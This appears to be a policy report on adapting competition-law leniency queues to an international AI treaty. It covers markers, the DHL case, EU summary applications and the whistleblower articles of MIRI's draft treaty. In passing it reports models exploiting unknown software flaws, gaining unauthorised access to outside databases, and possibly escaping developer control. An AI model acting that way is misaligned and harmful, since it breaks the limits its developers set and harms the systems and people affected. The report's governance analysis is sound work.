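# Designing a confession queue shared by an international AI body and national regulators

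## Confession queues and the problem of a second authority

A confession queue is the order in which an authority ranks the participants in a secret breach who admit to it. Competition authorities, the agencies that police price-fixing and similar offences, have run such queues for decades. They offer leniency, meaning immunity from penalties or a reduction in them, to participants who confess and cooperate. The United States adopted the first leniency programme in 1978, and the European Union followed in 1996. By 2018 more than 60 jurisdictions had one, according to *Challenges and Co-Ordination of Leniency Programmes* (2018), a background paper from the secretariat of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

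An international agreement on artificial intelligence could adopt the confession queue. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would allow inspections of suspected sites. As of December 2026, no international body exists to check compliance with an agreement of this kind. If states created one, it would work alongside national regulators, which can investigate or penalise AI developers in their own countries. A laboratory that wanted to confess would then have more than one queue to join.

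### The race to confess

The cartel in military hand grenades is a small example of how leniency works. From November 2007, two manufacturers, RUAG of Switzerland and Diehl of Germany, divided the countries of the European Economic Area between them, and neither sold grenades in the other's territory without the other's consent (Thomas, 2023, *Military hand grenade company fined €1.2 million over international cartel*). Firms with such an agreement can look, from the outside, much like firms that happen not to compete. Cartel members also hide the evidence because they know they are breaking the law, and an authority cannot watch thousands of industries at once.

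The arrangement lasted more than thirteen years before RUAG, one of its members, reported it. The European Commission's *Final Report of the Hearing Officer* (2023) gives the dates. RUAG applied for immunity on 15 April 2021, and the Commission, which enforces EU competition law, granted it conditionally on 12 November. Eleven days later, inspectors arrived unannounced at Diehl's premises. Diehl applied on 24 February 2022 for immunity or, failing that, a smaller fine. RUAG avoided a fine of about €2.5 million. Diehl paid €1.2 million, after a 50% reduction for cooperating and a further 10% for settling the case.

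Only the first confessor should escape entirely. If every member could have immunity at any time, each could wait until the inspectors arrived and then confess without penalty. When only one full immunity is available, waiting is risky because a partner may claim it first. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The members do best as a group if all keep silent, but each does worst if it keeps silent while another confesses.

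Suppose, using invented probabilities, that the Commission had a 10% chance of finding the cartel unaided. RUAG's expected fine for staying silent would then be 10% of €2.5 million, or €250,000. If there were also an even chance that Diehl would confess first, the probability of a fine would rise to 55% (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) and the expected fine to €1.375 million, ignoring any discount for coming second. With probabilities anything like these, a firm has more to fear from its partner than from the authority. It must weigh that risk against the cartel profits it would give up by confessing and the damages its customers might claim.

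The authority still matters, since a partner who sees no chance of being caught has little reason to confess. The OECD paper lists what leniency usually needs to work: a high risk of detection, significant sanctions and predictable treatment. The ordinary method of calculating fines does not always produce a significant sanction. In the grenade case it would have produced a very low fine, and the Commission used its discretion to raise it, according to its press release, *Antitrust*.

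Where the preconditions hold, authorities rely heavily on confessions. In a 2017 OECD survey, leniency applications accounted for roughly half of detected cartel cases in countries such as Canada, Germany and Korea, and for up to 80% in the EU. These figures cover only detected cartels, so they don't show how many stayed hidden. Better evidence of deterrence comes from the United States, where cartel discoveries rose after a 1993 reform of its leniency programme and then dropped sharply, which is consistent with fewer cartels forming.

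Critics also complain that confession queues are unfair, and this complaint is strongest when a breach has only two members. British prosecutors charged four former British Airways employees over fuel surcharges after Virgin Atlantic, the other airline involved, had confessed and obtained immunity. The trial collapsed in 2010. Critics objected that the two sides were about equally culpable and were treated differently only because Virgin confessed first. American policy partly addresses this objection by refusing leniency to an applicant who coerced others into the scheme or clearly led it.

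### How a marker works

A confession queue rewards firms for applying early, but a firm that has just discovered it took part in a cartel may need weeks to search its files and interview staff for the evidence an authority needs. Many authorities therefore grant a marker, which records the date and holds the applicant's place in the queue while it gathers that evidence.

In the United States, an applicant begins by emailing the Antitrust Division of the Justice Department or leaving it a voicemail. *Criminal Enforcement*, the section of the department's manual that governs leniency, requires the applicant to report that it has found some indication of its own criminal violation, describe the general nature of the conduct, and identify the industry, product or service precisely enough for the Division to check whether the first place in the queue is free. Its lawyers must also name their client.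 Authorities in the EU tend to ask for more at this stage, including the cartel's estimated duration, the other participants and any other authorities the applicant has approached, according to the OECD's *Executive Summary of the Discussion on the Use of Markers* (2015).

The authority then records the date and time, which determine the applicant's rank. In the United States, only one applicant at a time can hold a marker for a given conspiracy. According to the US Department of Justice's *Leniency Policy*, the Division judges an application under the policy in force when the applicant received its marker, which helps a firm that fears the terms may change after it confesses.

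The applicant then faces an initial deadline, generally of two weeks to 90 days. About 65% of OECD members will extend it for an applicant who is making an honest effort, and a common reason is that the evidence is in several countries. Authorities that refuse extensions worry about leaks, because a cartel member who hears of the confession can destroy documents before a raid.

An applicant perfects its marker by supplying the required evidence before the deadline, which makes its place in the queue final. Immunity takes longer. In the American system, the applicant then receives a conditional letter, and normally gets the final letter only when the investigation and any prosecutions are over.

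An applicant can also lose its place if its marker lapses because the evidence does not arrive, or if an authority withdraws the marker. Even after the marker stage, immunity depends on the applicant's conduct. The shipping company Stolt-Nielsen obtained an American marker in December 2002 and signed a leniency agreement the next month. In April 2003 the Justice Department withdrew the immunity after finding evidence that the company had continued to take part in the cartel. The department lost in court, but by then Stolt-Nielsen had handed over much incriminating material. Some commentators thought the episode made people inside other firms less willing to come forward.

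### Two authorities, two queues

All of this assumes that only one authority imposes penalties. An international cartel may break the law in a dozen countries, and immunity from one competition authority gives no automatic protection at any other. Each authority keeps its own queue with its own entry requirements. A firm can therefore be first at one authority and second at another, because another cartel member applied there sooner or because the firm's first filing there contained too little information to qualify.

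A firm's confession to one authority may lead another to open a case against it, and may be used as evidence in that case. Authorities keep applications confidential, but they often ask an applicant to waive confidentiality so that they can coordinate with colleagues abroad, and they sometimes carry out raids in several countries at once.

Suppose two authorities can each fine a firm €10 million for a breach, and each has a 10% chance of discovering it alone. If the firm stays silent, it expects to lose €2 million. If it confesses to the first authority, it receives immunity there, but if that raises the second authority's chance of proving a case to 80%, the firm expects to lose €8 million. On these invented figures, confessing to only one authority quadruples the firm's expected penalty, so a well-advised firm would stay quiet or apply to both on the same morning.

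A firm that applies to every authority may face incompatible demands. Some authorities require the applicant to have left the cartel before it applies, while others want it to stay in until they have prepared their raids, so that its partners suspect nothing.

How much this deters confession is uncertain. Some lawyers argue that it does the opposite, because more authorities mean more ways of getting caught, which makes first place in the queue worth more. The OECD summary found too little evidence to say that the complexity changes firms' decisions. Still, authorities and business groups have looked for remedies, including short placeholder filings at national authorities in Europe and a proposal for a single worldwide marker.

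### An undeclared training run

Suppose an AI agreement requires developers to declare every training run above a set amount of computation. A training run builds an AI model by passing data through large numbers of chips, often for months. Two laboratories, North and South, are based in different member states. They split one large run between their data centres so that each half stays below the threshold, exchange results every night, and declare nothing. Like the grenade makers, each holds proof against the other. Each also has staff and chips in both countries, so either national regulator can penalise either laboratory.

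On Monday morning North's lawyers report the run to the international body and obtain a marker. That afternoon South's lawyers, who know nothing of this, obtain markers from both national regulators. North confessed first but is now second in its own country's queue. It also has to decide that night whether to stop its half of the run, which South will notice by morning, or continue and prolong the breach it has just confessed to.

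A firm such as North would fear a penalty from whichever authority it failed to reach first. It might also fear losing permission to train models at all, or exposing its methods to foreign inspectors.

An employee's position depends on what he or she did. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) separates leniency, for participants who report themselves, from whistleblowing, for insiders who report what they have seen. An engineer who knowingly scheduled the undeclared jobs is a confessor and needs immunity, while a colleague who came across the logs is a whistleblower, who is usually not liable for anything but needs protection from the employer. An employee can be both. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, judged that 20–33% of their whistleblowers were complicit in the wrongdoing. Between 57% and 67%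 suffered retaliation, and four of the thirty received death threats. The sample came from lists of famous cases in which the whistleblower got a report out, so the rates may not hold for whistleblowers in general, but fear of retaliation is plainly reasonable.

Employees can also threaten their firm's place in the queue, so North may need to confess before its own engineers report it, as well as before South confesses. The more generous form of American corporate leniency, which automatically covers the firm's current staff, is available only if the Antitrust Division has not already heard about the conduct from someone else. An employee's tip can therefore rule out that form, although a narrower one may remain available. The Division has begun paying for such tips, with a first reward of $1 million, and legal commentary on Mondaq describes the payments as changing the calculation for firms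 that are thinking of confessing.

The third possible confessor is a government agency, perhaps a ministry that asked for the secret run or a regulator that ignored it. A fine would hardly trouble the agency, but it would fear how other member states might respond if they learned that its government had cheated. The individual official who made the decision might also fear prosecution for revealing state secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes asylum guarantees for whistleblowers and reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance.

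That fear of the state points to the first of two differences between an AI breach and a cartel. Competition law binds firms directly, whereas a treaty binds states and reaches firms only through national law. The draft superintelligence treaty places its verification duties on "each Party", meaning each state that has joined. North breaks no domestic law until its country passes one to implement the treaty. And when North confesses to the international body, it supplies evidence that its government failed to enforce the agreement. RUAG's confession created no such difficulty for Switzerland. A government in that position has a motive to keep its laboratories quiet, and a promise of leniency to the laboratory does not reduce the government's own liability.

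The other difference is that only a body able to punish can offer immunity. The US Justice Department can promise not to charge a firm because it decides whom to charge. An international body that could only inspect and report would have no penalty to waive. Its marker would prove that North came first but wouldn't oblige any regulator to act on it. Such a body might also depend on states for the threat of detection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work.

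States that wanted a shared queue would therefore have to settle three questions when they wrote the agreement. The first is whether national regulators must honour the date and rank of a marker from the international body. The second is which queue prevails when North is first in one and South is first in another. The third is what happens to a confession made to a national regulator whose own state ordered the breach.

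## Reporting channels in AI law and draft AI treaties

Developers of the most capable AI models must already report some of their failures to governments, and some laws protect employees who expose an employer. Judging from published accounts, none of these laws rewards a developer for confessing first. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would give people who report breaches much stronger protection than current law does, but it has no confession queue either.

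### Incident reports in the United States and the EU

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report incidents within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It will require annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

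California's law is mainly a way of collecting evidence about AI risks. According to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), first published by the Carnegie Endowment, developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check the disclosures. The report mentions recent events such as models exploiting unknown software flaws and models gaining unauthorised access to outside databases. A developer that reports such an event usually has no accomplice who might report it first. A secret training run that goes smoothly might not count as an incident.

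The EU's AI Act has a similar gap. Its definition of a serious incident was written for finished AI systems and fits the underlying models badly, so a model developer may not have to report an event that causes no physical damage, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. The European Commission, which alone enforces the rules for these models, has tried to fill the gap with guidelines that extend the definition to serious cybersecurity breaches of a model or its physical infrastructure. The guidelines would cover the theft of a model, but probably not a run that two laboratories agreed to hide.

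Of these laws, Article 99 of the AI Act comes closest to offering leniency. It lists the factors that national authorities weigh when they set a fine, including whether the operator reported its own infringement. A confession could therefore reduce a fine, but Article 99 doesn't grant immunity or give the first operator to confess any advantage over the second. Fines on providers of general-purpose models fall under Article 101 instead.

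Reporting deadlines give laboratories no reason to report before each other. Suppose California treated the undeclared run by North and South, the two laboratories in the earlier example, as an incident they had to report within 15 days. If North reported on day 3 and South on day 14, both would have complied, and South would have lost nothing by waiting. After day 15, a laboratory that had not reported would have even less reason to do so, since its report would reveal a missed deadline as well as the run. In a confession queue, the reward stays available until someone claims it, which suits a breach that may stay hidden for years.

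### The incident channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have agreed to exchange warnings about AI incidents. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent*, Associated Press, 2026). By the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit that week, the two governments had agreed to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents and to hold further talks in November, China's state news agency reported (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House described the channel in almost the same terms, but used "SI", for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both statements.

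The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Bessent has said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. In mid-November, officials still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

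A laboratory could not use this channel to confess, because only the two governments would send alerts. A government could in principle use it to admit its own breach, but the two countries have not agreed on any limit that a secret training run would break, and neither has offered anything in return for an admission. The channel is better suited to an accident that both governments want to contain, such as a model that has escaped its developer's control.

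### The whistleblower article in a draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all intellectual work. Its draft treaty has two versions, one on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and one in a November 2025 paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

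The paper bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. If North and South each carried out 0.9 × 10²² FLOP of a shared run, each half would appear to need no approval, but the whole run, at 1.8 × 10²² FLOP, would need it. The paper also restricts research into training methods designed to evade the limits, so an engineer who worked out how to split the run could have broken the research rules as well.

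Article X protects anyone who, in good faith, provides credible information about an actual, attempted or planned violation. It covers employees, contractors, public officials, suppliers and researchers, along with relatives and close associates who help them or are at risk because of them. In *Article X* on the If Anyone Builds It website, the person may report to the treaty's international agency or to any member state. The paper's version refers to "the coalition" instead of the agency, and assigns the agency's technical work to a Coalition Technical Body. Neither version specifies which recipient to choose.

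Both versions require the international body to run secure reporting channels that allow anonymity, and require member states to build domestic channels that are "interoperable" with them. Interoperable channels can exchange reports, which a shared queue would also need to do. But the article does not clearly require national regulators to pass on reports, and it sets no deadline for doing so.

The ban on retaliation covers dismissal, blacklisting, threats, imprisonment and cancelled visas, and it makes non-disclosure agreements unenforceable where they would prevent a protected report. A state that mistreated a whistleblower would be breaking the treaty. Under the paper's Article XI, the Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China, could then demand extra monitoring, require the state to give up AI hardware or call for sanctions.

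Member states must also offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, provide travel documents and coordinate a safe route out. According to MIRI's commentary, nuclear inspection agreements have no such protection, so an informant depends on domestic law if the government retaliates. The commentary cites two American precedents for the asylum offer. A 1949 law allowed the admission of up to a hundred defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law provided up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states. The 1951 Refugee Convention might need to be amended to clearly cover AI whistleblowers, according to the commentary.

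These protections help an engineer more than a laboratory. North cannot use safe conduct to move its data centres abroad, and as a company it is not an "individual" under Article X. The article would therefore give North no protection if its directors reported the run on its behalf.

### Immunity and filing order in the MIRI draft

MIRI expects some reports to come from people who took part in the breach, whom this report calls confessors. Its commentary suggests that people involved in a secret training run may themselves worry about the danger from superintelligence, and that protection could make it easier for them to speak. But neither version of Article X expressly grants participants immunity for the breach itself.

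The ban on retaliation includes "civil or criminal actions" among the forbidden measures, but the more natural reading seems to be that a state could still prosecute an engineer for her part in a run she reported. Retaliation means punishing someone for making a report, and a prosecutor who would have charged the engineer anyway is punishing her for the run. A defence lawyer might still argue that the ban gives her immunity. An engineer deciding whether to come forward would not want her freedom to depend on which reading a court preferred.

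The paper requires each state to set penalties strong enough to deter restricted research, and the commentary cites imprisonment under the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent. In a footnote, it suggests that states might explore extending the law on crimes against humanity to cover researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence at humanity's expense. A participant facing such charges would want a written promise of immunity before handing over any evidence.

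The broad reading would cause a different problem by removing the reason to report quickly, because the tenth participant to report in good faith would escape prosecution just as the first did. A treaty could combine the two approaches by protecting every whistleblower from retaliation and reserving immunity from penalties for the first participant to confess. It would then need a test for distinguishing whistleblowers from participants, since an employee can be both.

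Article IX of the paper's draft comes closest to inviting self-reports from laboratories. It requires each state to provide a secure way to report "inadvertent discoveries" that turn out to fall under the research restrictions, and to share those reports with the international body. This would help a team that stumbled on a forbidden training method, but not North and South, who split their run on purpose. Even the innocent team would be reporting to the agency that imposes penalties, with no stated promise of being spared.

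Neither version of Article X requires anyone to record the order in which reports arrive. The order hardly matters for whistleblowers, who all receive the same protection, but it would matter a great deal if the treaty offered immunity to only one participant. Suppose an engineer at North reported to the Coalition Technical Body on Monday morning and an engineer at South reported to her national regulator that afternoon. The two systems might exchange the reports within minutes, but the article would give neither authority a way to determine which engineer reported first, or whether a report to one authority counted as a report to the other.

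The paper adds a paragraph to Article X that is not in the website version. It requires the Coalition Technical Body to give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates, unfiltered, so that each can check compliance for itself. But an American or Chinese engineer who confessed to the international body would in effect also be confessing to their own government. The article separately allows the body to reveal a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary, and it does not specify which rule prevails when a report would identify its author.

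Reporting to a foreign government has a similar drawback. Under Article XI of the paper, a state that formally raises a concern about another state's compliance must notify that state, which then has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to provide clarification. A confessor in a cartel case usually has at least two weeks to perfect a marker. If a foreign government raised its concern promptly, the confessor's own government could learn of the breach while the confessor was still collecting documents. The short deadlines suit a fast-moving danger, but a treaty meant to encourage confessions as well would need to let governments delay the notice, at least when the breach posed no immediate threat.

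### Confessions and technical verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent methods for checking compliance. Three use features built into chips or devices attached to them, and the other three depend on personnel, for example through whistleblower programmes.

Two proposals from November 2026 put more weight on checking what developers or states have declared. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, discuss how the two countries could turn shared goals into concrete claims that each could check, using methods based on oversight, proof or infrastructure. They say these methods vary in maturity and that finding practical arrangements will take more research and testing. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain how companies develop and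 release frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

A confession can help where nobody has made a declaration to check. An auditor may find nothing wrong with North's declared data centre, while North's lawyers can point to the undeclared half of the run and name the laboratory that has the other half. But North is unlikely to confess unless it thinks someone might discover the run anyway. Beri and Baker, whose whistleblower study appeared in the previous section, similarly argue that states may cheat on an agreement if they see too little risk of discovery. Technical checks and confessions would therefore support each other, and states that relied on confessions to make up for weak inspections would probably receive few of them.

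### Evidence from thirty whistleblowers

No international AI agreement has produced confessions yet, so the closest evidence about individuals comes from whistleblowers in other fields. Beri and Baker randomly selected 30 cases from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. The researchers typically spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, reading press reports, interviews and other sources, and recorded 58 facts about the person, the organisation and the report. They gave a range where information was missing. They judged that fear of retaliation had affected 13 of the whistleblowers and could not tell for another 12, so the share is between 43% and 83%.

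At least 87% of the whistleblowers appeared to have a moral motive, often alongside others. A third seemed to hold a grudge, and 27% had a financial motive. People tend to describe their own motives kindly, so the researchers compared several accounts of each case. A separate study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers, who could have earned large rewards, also found that integrity, justice and altruism ranked highest. The 27% figure may understate how much money matters, since only four of the thirty whistleblowers in the first study used a legal process that could have paid them.

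Moral motives could lead a complicit engineer to confess, but they are a poor guide to how a laboratory would behave. A company's directors answer to investors, and their lawyers would compare the likely penalties for silence and confession, much as RUAG and Diehl presumably did. The study includes no companies that reported themselves. It also includes nobody who stayed silent, so it cannot show how many insiders knew of a breach and decided not to report it.

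The most useful finding for designing immunity would be how often whistleblowers fear legal consequences, but the evidence is thin. Beri and Baker found this fear in five cases, ruled it out in twelve and could not tell in thirteen, so the true share could be anywhere from 17% to 60%. They counted between six and ten complicit whistleblowers, too few to show whether such people worried more about prosecution than colleagues who had only seen the evidence. The sample also includes only people who came forward, so it leaves out anyone who stayed silent for fear of prosecution.

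Only four of the thirty sought anonymity, though the true demand is probably higher because famous cases are less likely to involve anonymous sources. All four obtained it at first, but two were later exposed. Beri and Baker recommend that an AI whistleblower office accept anonymous tips. Anonymity is harder for a confessor, because a regulator can act on an unsigned report about an undeclared run but can't promise immunity to someone it can't identify. A confessor could approach through a lawyer and stay unnamed for a few days, but would need to give a name before the immunity became final.

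Half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone inside their own organisation, although at least 83% of the final reports went to outsiders. Reporting internally first could affect who gets first place in a queue. If an engineer at North tells her manager about the secret run, the manager can call the company's lawyers, who can request a marker the same afternoon. The company may then have immunity, but the engineer will share it only if the rules cover current staff, as the more generous form of American corporate leniency does. If they don't, engineers who understood the rules would skip the manager and go straight to a regulator. Regulators would then learn of breaches sooner, but staff would be discouraged from raising concerns that a company could fix itself.

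Beri and Baker also recommend paying AI whistleblowers a share of the resulting penalty. American financial regulators pay 10–30%, and Beri and Baker suggest a higher share for AI unless the penalties are very large, because an insider may be giving up a lucrative career. MIRI warns in its commentary that some states may see this as paying citizens to betray their countries. The international body would also have no fine to share, because the measures Article XI allows the Executive Council to take fall on states and do not include fines. Under the MIRI draft, national agencies penalise people and organisations that do forbidden research, so a laboratory or engineer who confessed to the international body would still depend on those agencies for immunity and probably for any reward.

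## The European Union: separate queues with placeholder filings

A cartel member that confesses to the European Commission may still need immunity from national authorities. The Commission and national competition authorities enforce the same ban on cartels, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, but each keeps its own confession queue. EU law now lets a firm that confesses to the Commission send national authorities a summary application, a short filing that holds its place in their queues while the Commission handles the full case. This arrangement is probably the closest existing model for an international AI body that works alongside national regulators.

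### One ban and many authorities

EU Regulation 1/2003 gives the Commission and the national authorities parallel powers. They exchange information and decide who will take each case through the European Competition Network, which they form together. The Commission is considered "particularly well placed" to handle a case when a cartel affects competition in more than three member states. That is only guidance, and as the OECD paper points out, a firm that confesses to the Commission cannot be sure that the Commission will open a case.

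The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber) of 20 January 2016* (2016) describes how firms were supposed to deal with the separate queues. In a 2004 notice, the Commission warned them that an application to one authority did not count as an application to any other. It left firms to protect their own position and suggested that they consider filing with all the relevant authorities at the same time. Two years later, the network adopted a Model Leniency Programme with a standard form of summary application. National authorities promised to use their best efforts to align their rules with it. Italy did so in February 2007, a few months before the delivery company DHL relied on the new procedure.

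### DHL's place in the Italian queue

On 5 June 2007, DHL applied to the Commission for immunity over several cartels in international freight forwarding, the business of arranging transport for other companies' goods. In September the Commission granted it conditional immunity for the whole sector, covering sea, air and road.

DHL had also sent a summary application to the Italian competition authority on 12 July. The authority read it as covering sea and air freight only. DHL maintained that the application covered the whole market and gave no examples from road freight because DHL had not yet found any.

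Meanwhile Deutsche Bahn, the parent of DHL's rival Schenker, reported road freight to the Commission on 19 November, and Schenker filed a summary application about Italian road freight on 12 December. Eight days later DHL gave the Commission information about road freight in Italy, but it waited another six months before expressly extending its Italian application to cover road freight. By then a third firm, Agility, had also filed in Italy.

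| Firm | Application to the Commission | Italian filing that covered road freight, by the Italian authority's reading |
|---|---|---|
| DHL | 5 June 2007 | 23 June 2008 |
| Schenker | 19 November 2007 | 12 December 2007 |
| Agility | 20 November 2007, for a reduced fine | 12 May 2008 |

In June 2008 the Commission decided to pursue only the air freight cartel and left sea and road freight to the national authorities. DHL's immunity in Brussels could not protect it from an Italian fine for road freight. In June 2011 the Italian authority ranked Schenker first among the leniency applicants and did not fine it. The authority fined DHL €6.6 million, according to *ECJ* (2016), a note on the case by the law firm Noerr. DHL and Agility each received a discount of about half.

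DHL's six-month delay lost it second place. It had already lost first place, because Schenker filed before DHL had told even the Commission about Italian road freight. DHL might have stayed ahead if its July filing had explicitly mentioned road freight.

### Why the Court found no link

DHL argued in the Italian courts that the authority should have read its July filing together with its fuller application to the Commission. Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, referred the question to the Court of Justice, which gives binding interpretations of EU law.

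DHL relied partly on the Model Leniency Programme. The Court held that the programme bound no one, because the network is a forum for discussion and cooperation with no power to make binding rules. DHL replied that earlier rulings to this effect concerned national courts, whereas competition authorities had formally promised to follow the network's principles. The Court rejected this distinction because a member state may appoint a court as its competition authority, so DHL's argument would have made the programme binding on the authorities of some countries but not others.

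The Court also found no legal link between an application to the Commission and a summary application to a national authority, even where both describe the same cartel in the same terms. The EU had no single system for receiving confessions, so national law governed each national application. DHL had also proposed a more modest duty, requiring an authority that received the narrower of two filings to ask the firm or the Commission why it was narrower. The Court rejected this because it would weaken the applicant's duty to cooperate and create a hierarchy among applications that Regulation 1/2003 did not provide for. The applicant is therefore responsible for making the scope of each filing clear.

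The Court reasoned this way because EU legislation does not link the queues. Its reasoning does not show that linked queues would work badly, and an AI treaty could include such a link.

The Court's last answer, however, gives a reason for keeping queues separate. A firm that comes second at the Commission can get only a smaller fine there. But it may still be the first to inform a national authority, and can then receive full immunity if the Commission does not pursue that part of the cartel. The Court thought this suited the purpose of leniency, which is to keep cartel members uncertain about one another. Schenker's conduct supports this, because Schenker would have had less to gain by reporting the Italian road cartel if DHL's June application had automatically reserved first place in Italy. By its own account, DHL had not yet discovered that cartel.

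Lawyers who advise cartel members drew a different lesson from the case. Steptoe's *Resolving the Leniency Equation* argues that it showed an acute need for a single place to file within the EU. Separate queues do burden firms that confess first, since they must describe a cartel to several authorities before they fully understand it themselves.

### Summary applications under Directive 2019/1

EU legislators responded in December 2018 with *Directive (EU) 2019/1 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), which member states had to write into national law by February 2021. The directive kept the queues separate but turned summary applications from a recommendation into a legal requirement.

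Article 22 requires a national authority to accept a summary application from a firm that has applied to the Commission over the same secret cartel, either by requesting a marker or by filing in full. The application to the Commission must cover more than three member states. This gives confessors some certainty, because Article 21 lets national authorities refuse an ordinary marker.

The filing is short. The applicant gives its name and address, the other participants, the products and territories affected, and the duration and nature of the conduct. It lists the member states where the evidence is likely to be, and any leniency applications it has made or may make elsewhere, including outside the EU. The authority must check whether another firm has already applied. If none has and the filing is complete, it must tell the applicant so. Under Article 20, the applicant can ask for a written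 receipt showing the date and time.

The Commission is then the applicant's main contact until it decides whether to pursue the case. During this period national authorities may ask only for clarifications of the items in the summary. They can normally demand a full application only after the Commission has told them it will not pursue all or part of the case. An authority may demand one earlier only if it strictly needs it to define the case or decide who should handle it, and under the directive's recitals (its introductory explanations) this should happen very rarely. Without these limits, an applicant could face demands for complete evidence from a dozen authorities, most of which would never open a case.

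An authority that wants the full application sets a reasonable deadline for it. If the applicant meets the deadline, the full application counts as filed on the date of the summary. A summary application therefore works much like a marker, but it must also cover the same products, territories and duration as the application to the Commission, including any updates to that application.

DHL might have failed this condition. If its July filing covered only sea and air, it did not match the application in Brussels, and DHL would have had to update it, since the recitals make that the applicant's responsibility. Neither the recitals nor Article 22 makes clear whether an updated summary keeps its original date for the material added later. If it does, DHL's supplement of June 2008 could have ranked ahead of Schenker's filing of the previous December. Otherwise, a firm that uncovers a cartel piece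 by piece can lose priority on each new piece to a rival. National authorities may compare the two filings through the network, which would help them notice a mismatch, but the directive does not require them to.

The directive also leaves the most basic risk in place, which is that a rival can be first in any country where a firm has not applied. An application to the Commission alone secures no place in any national queue, so a firm that wants protection throughout the EU may have to send as many as 27 summary applications. De Brauw (2019), a Dutch law firm, objected that the directive fell short of the single filing point that many had called for after the DHL judgment. The OECD paper describes one such idea, in which applicants would deal only with the Commission, which would act as a sorting centre.

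Smaller cartels get even less help. If North and South, the laboratories with the undeclared training run, were a cartel in two EU member states, North would have no right to file summary applications. It would need a marker or a full application at each national authority.

A central confession does affect how national law treats employees. Article 23 protects current and former staff of a firm that applies for immunity to the authority pursuing the case, which may be the Commission. Staff must cooperate, and the firm must have applied before the authorities made the staff aware of proceedings against them. The protection extends to criminal penalties under national laws with largely the same aims as Article 101, although a member state may let its authorities weigh an employee's help against the case for punishment and only reduce the penalty. A prosecutor in one country may therefore have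 to spare an employee because the employer confessed elsewhere. An AI agreement could use the same rule to protect engineers even if its members refused to recognise each other's markers for laboratories.

### The Commission's power to take over a case

Article 11(6) of Regulation 1/2003 lets the Commission end the competition between queues. When the Commission opens proceedings in a case, national authorities lose their power to apply the EU cartel ban to it. If a national authority is already working on the case, the Commission must consult it first.

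Once the Commission has acted, only one authority remains, so the EU does not need to rank one queue above another. In the DHL case, the Commission kept air freight, so DHL's first place in the Brussels queue counted for that part of the case. It left road freight to other authorities, and in Italy Schenker's place in the Italian queue counted. The firms did not learn how the case would be divided until about a year after DHL confessed. Under the directive, the Commission should decide within "a reasonable period", but there is no fixed deadline.

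The Commission's power to take over a case can also hurt a firm that has confessed. A firm that had confessed only to the Italian authority would lose most of the benefit if the Commission took over the case and a rival had been the first to confess to the Commission. A related conflict arose in the Andean Community, a South American trade bloc, when its regional body ignored immunity that a national authority had granted.

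An international AI body with the same power could promise a laboratory that its first place would count, because no other regulator could then punish it for the breach. But governments would have to let the body remove their regulators from a case, and the body would need its own penalties. Otherwise, once it took over a case, nobody could punish the laboratories that had not confessed. Even EU governments, which accepted the Commission's power two decades ago, are wary of extending it. According to MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025), the Commission planned to propose changes to Regulation 1/2003 in the third quarter of 2026 and did not expect member states to agree on them before 2027. Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, objected that the Commission was considering centralising decisions in Brussels. Teresa Ribera,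 the commissioner responsible for competition, replied that it did not envisage eliminating national enforcement powers, Eunews (2026) reported.

### Limits on passing confessions between authorities

Firms would hesitate to confess in one country if the authority there could forward the confession to every other. Article 31(6) of the directive therefore restricts when national authorities may send each other leniency statements, the accounts of the cartel that firms prepare for their applications. An authority can share a statement if the applicant consents. Without consent, the receiving authority must already have an application from the same firm about the same infringement, and the firm must no longer be free to withdraw the information it submitted there. Without this last condition, a firm might withdraw its statement from the French authority, and the Italian authority could then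 send the French authority another copy.

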